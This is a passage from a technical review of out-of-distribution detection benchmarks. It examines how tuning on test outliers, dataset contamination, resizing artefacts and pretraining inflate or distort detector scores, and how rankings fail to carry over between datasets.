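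Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant for ODIN. This is plausible because, in their experiments, performance barely changed once the temperature exceeded about 100. But when Techapanurak and colleagues tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on one outlier dataset and tested them on all the others, average AUROC depended heavily on the tuning dataset, especially for the Mahalanobis detector. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, for example, greyscale digits and letters were the best tuning sets for detecting Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of clothing, but not for detecting photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

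They also found a real case like the letter in the corner. The cropped images that Liang and colleagues had released from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes, have a black frame two pixels wide. Many later papers used these images. ODIN's best-known result, the drop in miss rate from 34.7 to 4.3 percent, came from cropped Tiny ImageNet.

When Techapanurak and colleagues removed the frame from those images, ODIN's AUROC with one CIFAR-100 classifier fell from 94.5 to 88.5 percent. The softmax baseline's AUROC fell from 83.7 to 79.3 percent, so the frame made the outliers easier to detect even without tuning. ODIN still beat the baseline by about nine points, so the frame doesn't explain all of its advantage.

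### The OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that uses three datasets instead of two. Their OD-test works as follows:

1. Train on an ID dataset, which gives a family of possible detectors. For the softmax baseline, the family is one classifier with every possible threshold.
2. Choose the member that best separates held-out ID images from a dataset of validation outliers.
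3. Measure its accuracy on new ID images and a third dataset of test outliers.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

The experiments used six ID datasets, each with seven or eight sets of outliers, including random noise. This gave 46 pairs for the usual two-dataset test and 308 triplets for the OD-test. ID images and outliers had equal weight, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

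The clearest result came from a simple binary classifier, a neural network trained to tell ID images from the validation outliers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two datasets but averaged only 68 percent when the outliers came from a third dataset and the ID images came from the same source as before. If the network still accepted nearly all the ID images, it detected only about 36 percent of the new outliers.

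Other methods also did worse with a third dataset, and those that could fit the validation outliers most closely tended to decline the most. ODIN did best on the larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80 percent. So although ODIN's developers tuned it on the test outliers, it detected unfamiliar ones better than the other methods did.

However, the accuracy figures mix two problems, a poorly placed threshold and a score that has adapted to one outlier dataset. In step 2, the validation outliers determine the threshold as well as any other settings. If the new outliers score lower than the validation outliers, accuracy can fall even if the detector still ranks the new ones above nearly all ID images. A hospital could avoid this problem by setting its threshold from ordinary scans. Testing for the second problem requires a measure of ranking, such as the AUROC.

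### Held-out images and held-out datasets

Donghoon Lee and Shinjin Kang made that measurement in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They used 11 classifiers for ImageNet-1K, with five outlier datasets, and six classifier designs for CIFAR-100, with six outlier datasets. They divided the ID test images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted each detector in two ways:

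- **Held-out images.** Fit the detector to $A$ and $t_a$, then test it on $B$ and $t_b$. The test images are new, but the outlier dataset is familiar.
- **Held-out dataset.** Fit the detector to $A$ and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets, then test it on $B$ and $t_b$. The detector has never seen an image from dataset $t$.

Let $w(t)$ be the AUROC with held-out images and $h(t)$ the AUROC with a held-out dataset. The inflation is the average difference over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of outlier datasets:

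$$I = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in \mathcal{T}}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

Both protocols use the same test images and the same ID images for fitting. They differ only in the outliers used for fitting, so $I$ measures how much a detector gains from fitting it on outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers.

The table gives the AUROC in percent under both protocols for several detectors. The features are the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer. The 13 measurements are summaries of an image, such as its distance from the nearest class and the gap between its two largest logits.

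| What the detector fits | ImageNet-1K, held-out images | ImageNet-1K, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out images | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, tuned on validation outliers | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, tuned for each test dataset | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| A weight for each of 13 measurements | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
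| A weight for each feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| A neural network on the features | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

On ImageNet, weighting the features appears to raise the untuned detector's AUROC by 9.8 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points on a new outlier dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1 on a new outlier dataset, so the hospital would have done better with the untuned detector.

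The gap is even wider at a usable threshold, set to give 5 percent false alarms. On ImageNet, the detector that weights the features misses 5 percent of outliers when they are new images from a dataset used for tuning, but 35 percent when they come from a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rises from 26 to 80 percent.

Memorisation of the training images can't explain these results, because the test images are new under both protocols. The number of fitted parameters also explains little. Lee and Kang fitted networks of different sizes to the same 13 measurements. Going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised the inflation only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on a held-out dataset stayed at about 90 percent. With 13 random combinations of the features in place of those measurements, the inflation was 10.9 points on ImageNet and 20.4 on CIFAR-100, even with only 13 parameters.

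Inflation depended more on whether the detector could tell which classes an image resembled. Lee and Kang showed this by giving the detector a list of an image's distances from all the classes, in one of two orders. In the first, they kept the distances in class order, so the detector could learn, for instance, that outliers tend to be near the class "spider web". In the second, they sorted the distances from smallest to largest, which hides the classes but keeps all the numbers. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the list in class order and 3.1 with the sorted list. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8, and inflation was higher with the list in class order for all 17 classifiers.

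A bit of geometry explains the pattern. Picture the average ID image and the average image of outlier dataset $t$ as two points, with an arrow from the first to the second. A linear detector, which scores images by a weighted sum, works best if it looks along this arrow. If it has seen only other outlier datasets, it looks along their average arrow instead. Let $\|\Delta_t\|$ be the length of the arrow for $t$, measured relative to the spread of the data, and $\theta_t$ the angle between the two arrows. The separation that the detector loses is

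$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the arrow is 2 long and both groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores inputs exactly along the arrow has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92 percent. Across Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, $\cos\theta_t$ averaged 0.91 when the input concealed the classes and 0.42 when it revealed them. With those values, the AUROC on a new dataset would be about 90 percent in the first case and 72 percent in the second.

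The formula's values had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation. The formula assumes a linear detector and equal spread in both groups, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

Lee and Kang's held-out protocol requires little extra work, because researchers who fit a detector to outliers usually have several outlier datasets. How well it works depends on how varied those datasets are. When Lee and Kang fitted the unsorted ImageNet distances to one other outlier dataset, the inflation was 13.7 points. With four others it was 8.3 and still falling, so a larger collection would probably help further. But if every dataset shares some quirk that real outliers lack, leaving one out won't reveal it.

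### Why tuning one constant can be safe

The second row of the table describes a common practice in OOD research, and it shows no inflation on either benchmark. Here the detector's novelty score is

$$S(x) = d_{\min}(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\,d_c(x)$$

where $d_c(x)$ is the squared distance from class $c$, $d_{\min}(x)$ is the smallest of these distances and $\mathrm{Var}_c$ is their variance across classes. Lee and Kang chose the constant $\alpha$ from 26 values using half of OpenOOD's designated validation dataset. The average AUROC was as good with this value as with one chosen on all the outlier datasets except the one in the test. The difference was 0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

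With only $\alpha$ to adjust, the detector can't learn much about a particular dataset. When $\alpha$ is zero, it ranks images by their distance from the nearest class. Larger values favor images that are much closer to some classes than to others. No value of $\alpha$ can make the detector single out spider webs or a black frame, because neither quantity in the formula indicates which class an image is near.

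Choosing the best $\alpha$ separately for each test dataset, as in the third row, raises the AUROC by only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100 over a value chosen on the other datasets. The best value on validation outliers is therefore usually good enough on other datasets.

The validation and test outliers weren't fully separate. The validation dataset, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, was also one of the test datasets, so the constant was tuned on other images from the same source. The averages over five or six datasets could hide a slightly inflated score on that dataset, but they show that the constant worked on the others.

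Even a single constant can be tuned badly if the validation outliers are too strange. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned a nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet-1K. The detector's only constant is the number of neighbouring training images it uses. Its AUROC for photographs of plants and animals was 64 percent when tuned on images of random noise and 86 percent when tuned on adversarial examples. Noise is so unlike any photograph that it is little help in choosing settings that will separate one kind of photograph from another.

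Tuning only a single constant limits how much a detector can learn about the validation outliers, but the outliers still have to be reasonable examples. Otherwise, tuning may choose a poor constant, which makes the reported result worse rather than inflating it. OpenOOD's validation split seems adequate for detectors with one constant, but Lee and Kang's results don't show that it is adequate for a detector that uses it to fit hundreds of weights.

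### Training on auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure gives outliers far more influence than tuning does. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The method also trains the classifier on auxiliary outliers, teaching it to give every class about the same probability for them, so that its confidence is low. This is intended to make its confidence low for other kinds of outliers too.

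How well the test measures detection of new kinds of outlier depends on how the auxiliary and test outliers overlap. The two sets might share images, or contain different images of the same classes. They might also contain different classes but come from the same dataset, with the same camera or image processing. Removing duplicate images eliminates only the most obvious of these overlaps.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* describes a way to prevent the same outlier classes from appearing in both training and testing. It adapts cross-validation, which divides data into several parts and uses each in turn for testing. DCV-ROOD divides the ID images so that each part contains every class, but it keeps all the images of an outlier class in one part. For example, a detector trained on images of the digits 0 to 7 might be tested only on 8s and 9s.

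In experiments from the same work, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues averaged results over 100 random splits, each with separate outlier classes for training and testing. The table gives the detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate for a detector that computes an "energy" score from all the logits.

| ID data | Outliers | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (digits) | 16% | 97% |
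| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 57% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 33% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 27% |
| Some classes of CIFAR-100 | Other classes of CIFAR-100 | 34% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 69% | 72% |

Outlier exposure raised the detection rate greatly when the outliers came from a different collection of images than the inliers, but only slightly when both came from the CIFAR datasets. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both show everyday objects and count as near outliers for CIFAR-100, but CIFAR-10's images have the same format and resolution as CIFAR-100's, while Tiny ImageNet's are twice as wide and high. The classifier could have learned to notice a difference in sharpness, which would help with unseen Tiny ImageNet classes but not with CIFAR-10.

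Other explanations are possible. Some CIFAR-10 classes resemble CIFAR-100 classes, so those outliers may be harder to learn. Still, detecting 97 percent of unseen digits after training on other digits is little evidence of how well the detector would handle a blurry photo or an unfamiliar animal.

DCV-ROOD makes results more stable. In ten runs, it nearly always produced the same significant differences between methods as the 100 random splits did. But both procedures drew on the same pairs of datasets, so their agreement isn't evidence of how detectors perform on outliers from other datasets. Researchers who use outlier exposure could combine DCV-ROOD with a test on outlier datasets not used in training. Lee and Kang say that the original work on outlier exposure scored detectors on unseen sources, and that in later work outlier exposure's advantage shrank as the benchmark grew.

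Training on familiar outliers is reasonable if those are the ones the system will receive in use. A hospital that often receives scans of children by mistake should use some of those scans for training. The detector would then be good at flagging children's scans, but the hospital would need a separate test to find out whether it also flags scans from a broken scanner.

### Tuning without outliers

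One way to avoid leaking information from real outliers is to tune without them. Mondal and colleagues do this by treating some of the training classes as new. For CIFAR-10, they leave out between one and five of the ten classes, train a new classifier on the rest, and use the missing classes as outliers. They repeat this with ten random selections of classes for each number left out, which requires 50 extra classifiers. They then look for settings that work well on average and apply them to the original classifier, which was trained on all ten classes.

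They compared this approach with tuning on OpenOOD's validation outliers, using five detectors with between one and seven constants. They considered the results generally comparable, but on the two ImageNet benchmarks, their approach gave a higher AUROC on near outliers in eight of ten cases and a lower one on far outliers in all ten, by as much as 3.4 points.

The pattern makes sense because a left-out ImageNet class is a near outlier. Its photographs come from the same collection as the other classes and differ only in what they show. Tuning on them prepares a detector for unfamiliar objects but not for an unfamiliar style of picture. Similarly, a hospital that tuned its detector by leaving out one disease at a time would learn little about how well it detects scanner faults.

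Some of the lost performance may never have been achievable in deployment. OpenOOD's validation outliers for ImageNet share a source with some of the test outliers, so tuning on the validation outliers could give a detector a slight advantage on the test. Lee and Kang's results suggest this advantage is small for detectors with one constant.

Lee and Kang also tried leaving out classes to choose their own constant on CIFAR-100. The tuned detector performed worse than the untuned one, and the chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out. Training many classifiers also takes time. Mondal and colleagues needed about half an hour per experiment for fairly small image classifiers, and they acknowledge that the approach could require too much computation for large language models.

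A score with no constants avoids the problem of choosing their values. The untuned detector in Lee and Kang's table, VarRatio, uses the same two quantities as their adjustable score but takes a ratio:

$$S(x) = \log\frac{d_{\min}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}_c\,d_c(x)}$$

VarRatio's average AUROC was the highest of 11 detectors on both benchmarks, even though Lee and Kang gave four of the other detectors an unfair advantage by choosing their constants on the test outliers. On CIFAR-100's near outliers, however, VarRatio reached 76.5 percent, below the softmax baseline's 78.1, so avoiding constants doesn't guarantee a good detector for every kind of outlier.

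Techapanurak and colleagues instead changed the classifier's last layer. Their novelty score depends on the angle between an image's features and the direction the classifier associates with each class. It has no constants to tune, and it consistently outperformed the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector when the tuning and test outliers came from different datasets. The change slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 2.5 percentage points for one network on CIFAR-100, so they suggest keeping the original classifier for labelling images and using the modified one only to detect outliers.

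Outliers can still influence the design of such a score. Techapanurak and colleagues compared several versions of the last layer by their AUROC on resized Tiny ImageNet, which was also one of their test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROC ranged from 62 percent to 97.7 percent, the latter for the version they recommend. The finished detector has nothing to tune, but its developers could see how well each design detected some of the test outliers.

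## What the standard outlier datasets represent

Even a detector that nobody has tuned on outliers gets its published score from particular pairs of datasets. For most pairs, the only check is that none of the second dataset's labels appear in the classifier's label list. An image can pass that check and still be a poor example of novelty. It may show a familiar object under another name, or differ from the ID images in some irrelevant way, like the letter in the corner of the clinic's X-rays. If the classifier started out as a large pretrained model, its pretraining data may also have included the "novel" class.

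### Outliers that show familiar objects

ImageNet-1K's classes cover a good part of what people photograph, so it is hard to find pictures that contain none of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) drew 400 random images from each of 12 commonly used outlier sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 classes. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7 percent of any sample. The table shows their results for eight of the sets.

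| Outlier set | Images showing an ID class | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 70% |
| Species (living things) | 57.0% | 72% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet-21K classes) | 41.6% | 79% |
| C-OOD (other ImageNet-21K classes) | 38.2% | 81% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O (other ImageNet-21K classes) | 20.2% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% | 98% |
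| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 99% |

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases only the picture overlaps with an ImageNet class, such as a photograph labelled "sky" that has a plane in it or one labelled "striped" that shows a zebra.

The last column is a rough calculation. Suppose a share $q$ of the supposed outliers are really ID, and that they score like any other ID image. Each of them beats a random ID image half the time. If $A$ is the detector's AUROC on the real outliers, then

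$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-q)\,A + \frac{q}{2}$$

so a perfect detector, with $A = 1$, gets only $1 - q/2$. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate it would also accept 95 percent of the ID images in SSB-hard, for an apparent miss rate of about 40 percent.

ASH scored 95.7 percent on the far outliers of OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, which is higher than the 94.5 percent average of the ceilings this calculation gives for the three far sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). If the audit's percentages hold for the full datasets, ASH must tend to give images of familiar objects higher novelty scores than ordinary ID images, and this raises its benchmark score. Some of those images may well be odd, such as a close-up of a zebra's stripes, but the objects in them are still familiar, so the benchmark score isn't a clean measure of how well ASH detects novelty.

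More often, contamination makes a detector look worse than it is, and it affects good detectors most. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, and was scored as missing an outlier. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with little confidence and was credited with detecting one.

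In tests with one strong classifier, removing the ID images from the Species sample lowered the softmax baseline's miss rate by 25.6 percentage points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 33.2. For Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore changed the difference between the two detectors' miss rates by about seven points on each dataset, more than many of the improvements that papers report.

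Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three authors researched every class, looked at every image themselves, and threw out anything ambiguous.

Detecting outliers was still hard when they were clean. The best detector on NINCO missed 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier mostly took for sea lions, as many people would. It also missed 84 percent of doughnuts (taken for bagels) and 73 percent of chicken quesadillas (taken for burritos). Few detectors consistently beat the softmax baseline across the many classifiers in the study.

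Contamination can also involve a whole class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the outliers, and got an AUROC of 0.326, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The model had trained on memos, and the detector had used those memos to learn what ordinary documents look like. The detector therefore correctly scored memos as more familiar than the held-out documents of the other classes, which counted as an error in the test. When Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the model and refitted the detector, the AUROC on memos was 0.911.

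The mistake is easy to make because people building a difficult test look for classes that resemble the others. Balachandran proposes an easy check, which is to train a simple classifier, with labels, to separate the suspect class from the ID data. If the classifier succeeds almost perfectly while every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the detector's training data. In a trial with known answers, this rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

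The same rule flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, in which the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers. That pair had no leak, but CIFAR-10 is hard to tell from CIFAR-100. So this kind of leak seems to be absent from the usual pairs of image datasets, unlike the stray zebras and oranges. It is mainly a risk for people who create outliers by splitting a single dataset, as a hospital might do with its own scans.

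### Detecting the source instead of the object

Differences in how people collected or processed two datasets usually have the opposite effect and make detectors look better. Suppose the hospital borrows scans of children from a clinic with a different scanner. Two measurements separate them from the hospital's own adult scans. One depends on anatomy and is higher by 0.5 standard deviations for children. The other depends on image contrast and is higher by 2 standard deviations for the clinic's scanner. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, three detectors have these AUROCs:

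| What the detector uses | Children scanned at the clinic | Children scanned at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 64% | 64% |
| Contrast | 92% | 50% |
| The best combination for the clinic's scans | 93% | 53% |

A researcher who had only the clinic's scans would choose the last detector, which is nearly useless for children who come to the hospital. Of the three, only the detector that uses anatomy recognises children to any useful degree, and its performance is mediocre.

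Two of the most popular outlier sets for CIFAR had a similar but subtler fault. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced them alongside the cropped images with the black frame. They are versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that ODIN's developers shrank to the size of CIFAR images, 32 by 32 pixels. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) explains that researchers typically shrink images with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest. This can leave jagged edges and speckles that a more careful method would smooth out.

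*CSI* (2020) tested how far such artefacts alone could take a detector. Its test score uses no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs, and takes the distance from the average for the training images:

$$S(x) = \big|\,\text{TV}(x) - \overline{\text{TV}}_{\text{train}}\,\big|$$

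An image is "novel" if it is unusually rough or unusually smooth. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Outliers | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original small version | 95.7% |
| ImageNet, original small version | 90.5% |
| LSUN, resized properly | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, resized properly | 52.8% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

A score that cannot be used to distinguish a truck from a bedroom reached 95.7 percent on a benchmark for recognising new kinds of image. On corrected versions of the benchmark, with better resizing, it did no better than chance. The corrected versions also contain different pictures, so the resizing may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains most of it. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the same resizing artefacts in the original files.

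The SVHN images are undamaged, but house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a detector can do well on this far outlier set without recognising anything. Lee and Kang's experiments with held-out datasets showed that a detector fitted to outliers will learn this sort of difference, but the smoothness score benefited from it without being fitted to any outliers.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove such differences for ImageNet. (This is not the Yang of OpenOOD.) They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K itself comes, so both sides of the test went through the same process of collection. Outliers from ImageNet-21K are also the ones most prone to contamination, so most of the work went into choosing classes:

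1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" has to go because ImageNet-1K includes ice cream.
2. Remove all living things, because their categories overlap in untidy ways. A picture labelled "herbivore" may show cattle.
3. Remove classes that a classifier could reasonably group with an ID class. If the only ID classes were dogs and vehicles, for example, the classifier might have learned "animal", and a cat would be a doubtful outlier.
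4. Inspect the remaining classes by hand and remove those that look the same as an ID class, such as violas and violins.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues tested the softmax baseline and eight other detectors, averaging each detector's AUROC over 13 classifiers. The table compares seven of these detectors on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source.

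| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Largest cosine similarity | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |

Several years of apparent progress in detectors nearly disappear when the outliers come from the same source as the ID images. ASH leads the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers do come from that source, ASH is slightly behind the baseline, and no detector leads the baseline by as much as one point.

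Two further experiments suggest that the newer detectors were responding to image properties such as zoom, blur and noise. In one, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98 percent confidence. ViM had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99 percent of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but it scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62 percent. The other experiment used classifiers with random weights, which had learned nothing, so no image could be more familiar to them than another. Detectors on these classifiers still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, but on ImageNet-OOD they performed at about chance, as they should.

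A benchmark that mixes new objects with new styles can't show which of the two a detector is responding to. Whether a detector should flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar style is a separate question.

ImageNet-OOD also has weaknesses. It contains no animals or plants, so it can't test how detectors handle fur seals. The final check for mislabelled images took six hours, or about two-thirds of a second per image if it covered all of them, so some images probably still have familiar objects in the background. The 13 classifiers tested were all convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues did find detectors that clearly beat the baseline on NINCO, mainly with transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

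NINCO is cleaner than ImageNet-OOD, but most of its pictures come from other sources, which may differ from ImageNet in ways nobody has noticed. Anyone who builds an outlier set faces this tradeoff, because outliers from the same source as the training data tend to show familiar objects, while outliers from elsewhere tend to look different for irrelevant reasons. Careful inspection helps remove familiar objects but does less about irrelevant differences, because people may not see a difference that a network can use.

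### Classes that a pretrained model has already seen

The transformers that did so well on NINCO were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before they were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. One of ImageNet-21K's roughly 21,000 categories is "fur seal", so these models may have trained on thousands of examples of a class that counts as new in the test.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps because the model has already seen some of the outlier classes. If so, it should have helped most with the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K, but they found no substantial difference. Having seen a class before also doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it. A transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92 percent of the fur seals, yet the best detector, which used a transformer pretrained on the same data, missed nearly all of them. Pretraining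 seems to help by giving the model better features in general.

That single check covered 64 classes and was possible only because the contents of ImageNet-21K are public. Vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of images with accompanying text, are much harder to check because their developers often keep the training data secret. Even when the data are public, they contain so many kinds of things that there may be no list of the classes the model hasn't seen.

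Some researchers define novelty by the task instead of the training data, so an image counts as OOD if it shows none of the listed classes, regardless of what the model saw in training. This definition is consistent and easy to test, though the detector then only has to find images that don't belong to the task. A hospital may need exactly that, but it shouldn't conclude that the detector would also notice something the model has never seen.

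Another approach is to leave a class out of the final stage of training, as Balachandran did with the memos. The class is then new to the detector, though not necessarily to the pretrained model underneath. A third is to choose a specialised subject and a known pretraining set. *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, started its classifiers from models pretrained on ImageNet-1K or on a public collection of videos. Neither is likely to contain brain scans or stained tissue, although the paper chose the models for performance and didn't offer them as proof that the outliers were new.

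In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to show that data are novel to vision-language models. They argue that searching for unseen categories is hopeless for these models, so they looked for familiar categories in unfamiliar circumstances, such as an object with an unusual shape or one with little connection to the rest of the scene. They started with labelled photographs of everyday scenes and streets, and used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched each of its labels. Each model flagged a label if its score was very low or if another label scored higher. Labels flagged by both models went into the hard set, and those flagged by only one went into the easier set. People then checked samples of the results.

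The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. GPT-4o answered 92 percent of the questions correctly for ordinary image-label pairs but 65 percent for the hard set. For LLaVA-NeXT, a smaller open model, accuracy fell from 85 to 63 percent. The benchmark measures the accuracy of the models' answers and does not involve a detector that gives novelty scores.

Lin and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the pairs are OOD:

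- **Training data.** They made a second set by the same rules from the training portions of their sources and looked for matching pairs of image and text in the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the 50, they could put the overlap at no more than 5 percent.
- **Similarity.** A statistical test found that this second set and the benchmark had nearly the same distribution, so they apply the result on training data to the benchmark too.
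- **Behaviour.** Closed models, whose training data they couldn't inspect, lost about as much accuracy as the open ones.

The evidence from training data is the strongest because it concerns what the models saw. But it shows only that matching pairs are rare, not that the models have seen nothing similar, and they have certainly seen cups and cars. From the 49 successes, Lin and colleagues estimate that the data would be OOD for at least 89 percent of comparable models. That estimate treats the models as independent, although many vision-language models share training data.

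The behavioural evidence that OODBench's image-label pairs are novel is close to circular. Lin and colleagues selected the pairs because two vision-language models did poorly on them, and other vision-language models then did poorly too. Novel pairs could produce this result, but so could pairs in which the labelled object is tiny or half hidden. Their rule for ranking labels makes the second explanation quite likely, since only one label can score highest in a photograph with several objects. OODBench is a useful collection of hard examples, but these results don't establish how many of them are new to the models.

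### Do rankings carry over?

A flawed outlier dataset would matter less if the best detector on one dataset were also the best on others, because a hospital could then choose a detector by its leaderboard rank and ignore the exact scores.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested this on 16 dataset pairs from three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven outlier sets. They trained the same kind of network in the same way each time and used no outliers for tuning. They repeated everything with a tenth of the training data. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs each detector had the highest AUROC.

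| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax baseline | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax baseline | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

The left-hand column is less damaging to leaderboards than the paper's title suggests. Winning 14 of 16 pairs is a fairly consistent lead, although the pairs share datasets and so don't count as 16 separate trials. The right-hand column is more worrying. Only the amount of ID data has changed, but Mahalanobis falls from clearly better than ODIN to clearly worse on the same outliers. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the matrix describing how the features normally vary, which is hard to estimate from few images. A hospital with a small archive could easily have this problem.

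They also built two small examples with points on a plane, to show that such reversals don't depend on details of training. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the training points and far from the boundary between the two classes. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it is more confident about every outlier than about any ID point. The softmax baseline therefore has an AUROC of 0 percent, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point has 100 percent. In the second, the outliers lie near the boundary, next to a few stray training points, and the softmax baseline gets 100 percent while the distance detector gets 32.5 percent. No single score can be best in both examples because, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies, the best ranking depends on where the outliers are.

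De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same thing with vision-language models. Their detectors are "zero-shot", meaning that the user supplies only the names of the ID classes and trains nothing. They compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, including birds, food, satellite images and line drawings, and repeated part of the study with three models. On its worst dataset, every detector missed at least 89 percent of outliers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Changing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 settings.

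Their explanation is fairly simple. The model gives an image a similarity $\ell_c$ to the name of each class $c$. A detector can use the level, $\max_c \ell_c$, which is how well the image matches its best class. It can also use the sharpness, $\max_c \ell_c - \text{mean}_c\,\ell_c$, which is how far the best class stands out from the others. MCM, the zero-shot version of the softmax baseline, sees only sharpness. With $K$ classes and a high temperature $T$, its score for how familiar an image is comes to approximately

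$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\Big(\max_c \ell_c - \text{mean}_c\,\ell_c\Big)$$

An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to three classes matches every class better than an image with 0.20, 0.10 and 0, but MCM gives both the same score because the gaps between the similarities are equal. On a dataset of bird species, where the overall level of similarity separates the birds from the outliers almost perfectly, MCM missed 23 percent of outliers, while a detector based on the largest similarity missed 2 percent. On ImageNet, where most familiar images match one of the 1,000 class names clearly better than the rest, the gaps are a better guide than the overall level.

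Some detectors add a list of unrelated words from WordNet, a dictionary database, and flag images that match those words better than the class names. One of them, NegLabel, had a miss rate 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. The method chose nearly the same words each time, and they were useful only for some kinds of image.

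Many of the 17 ID datasets in the study by De la Jara and colleagues shared the same ImageNet-based outliers, so a detector might have to tell a satellite image from a photograph of a dog. Such dataset pairs aren't very realistic, so the study doesn't show which detector would work best in any actual use. It does show that a leaderboard for one set of pairs doesn't predict the results on another, even when the same people run the same code.

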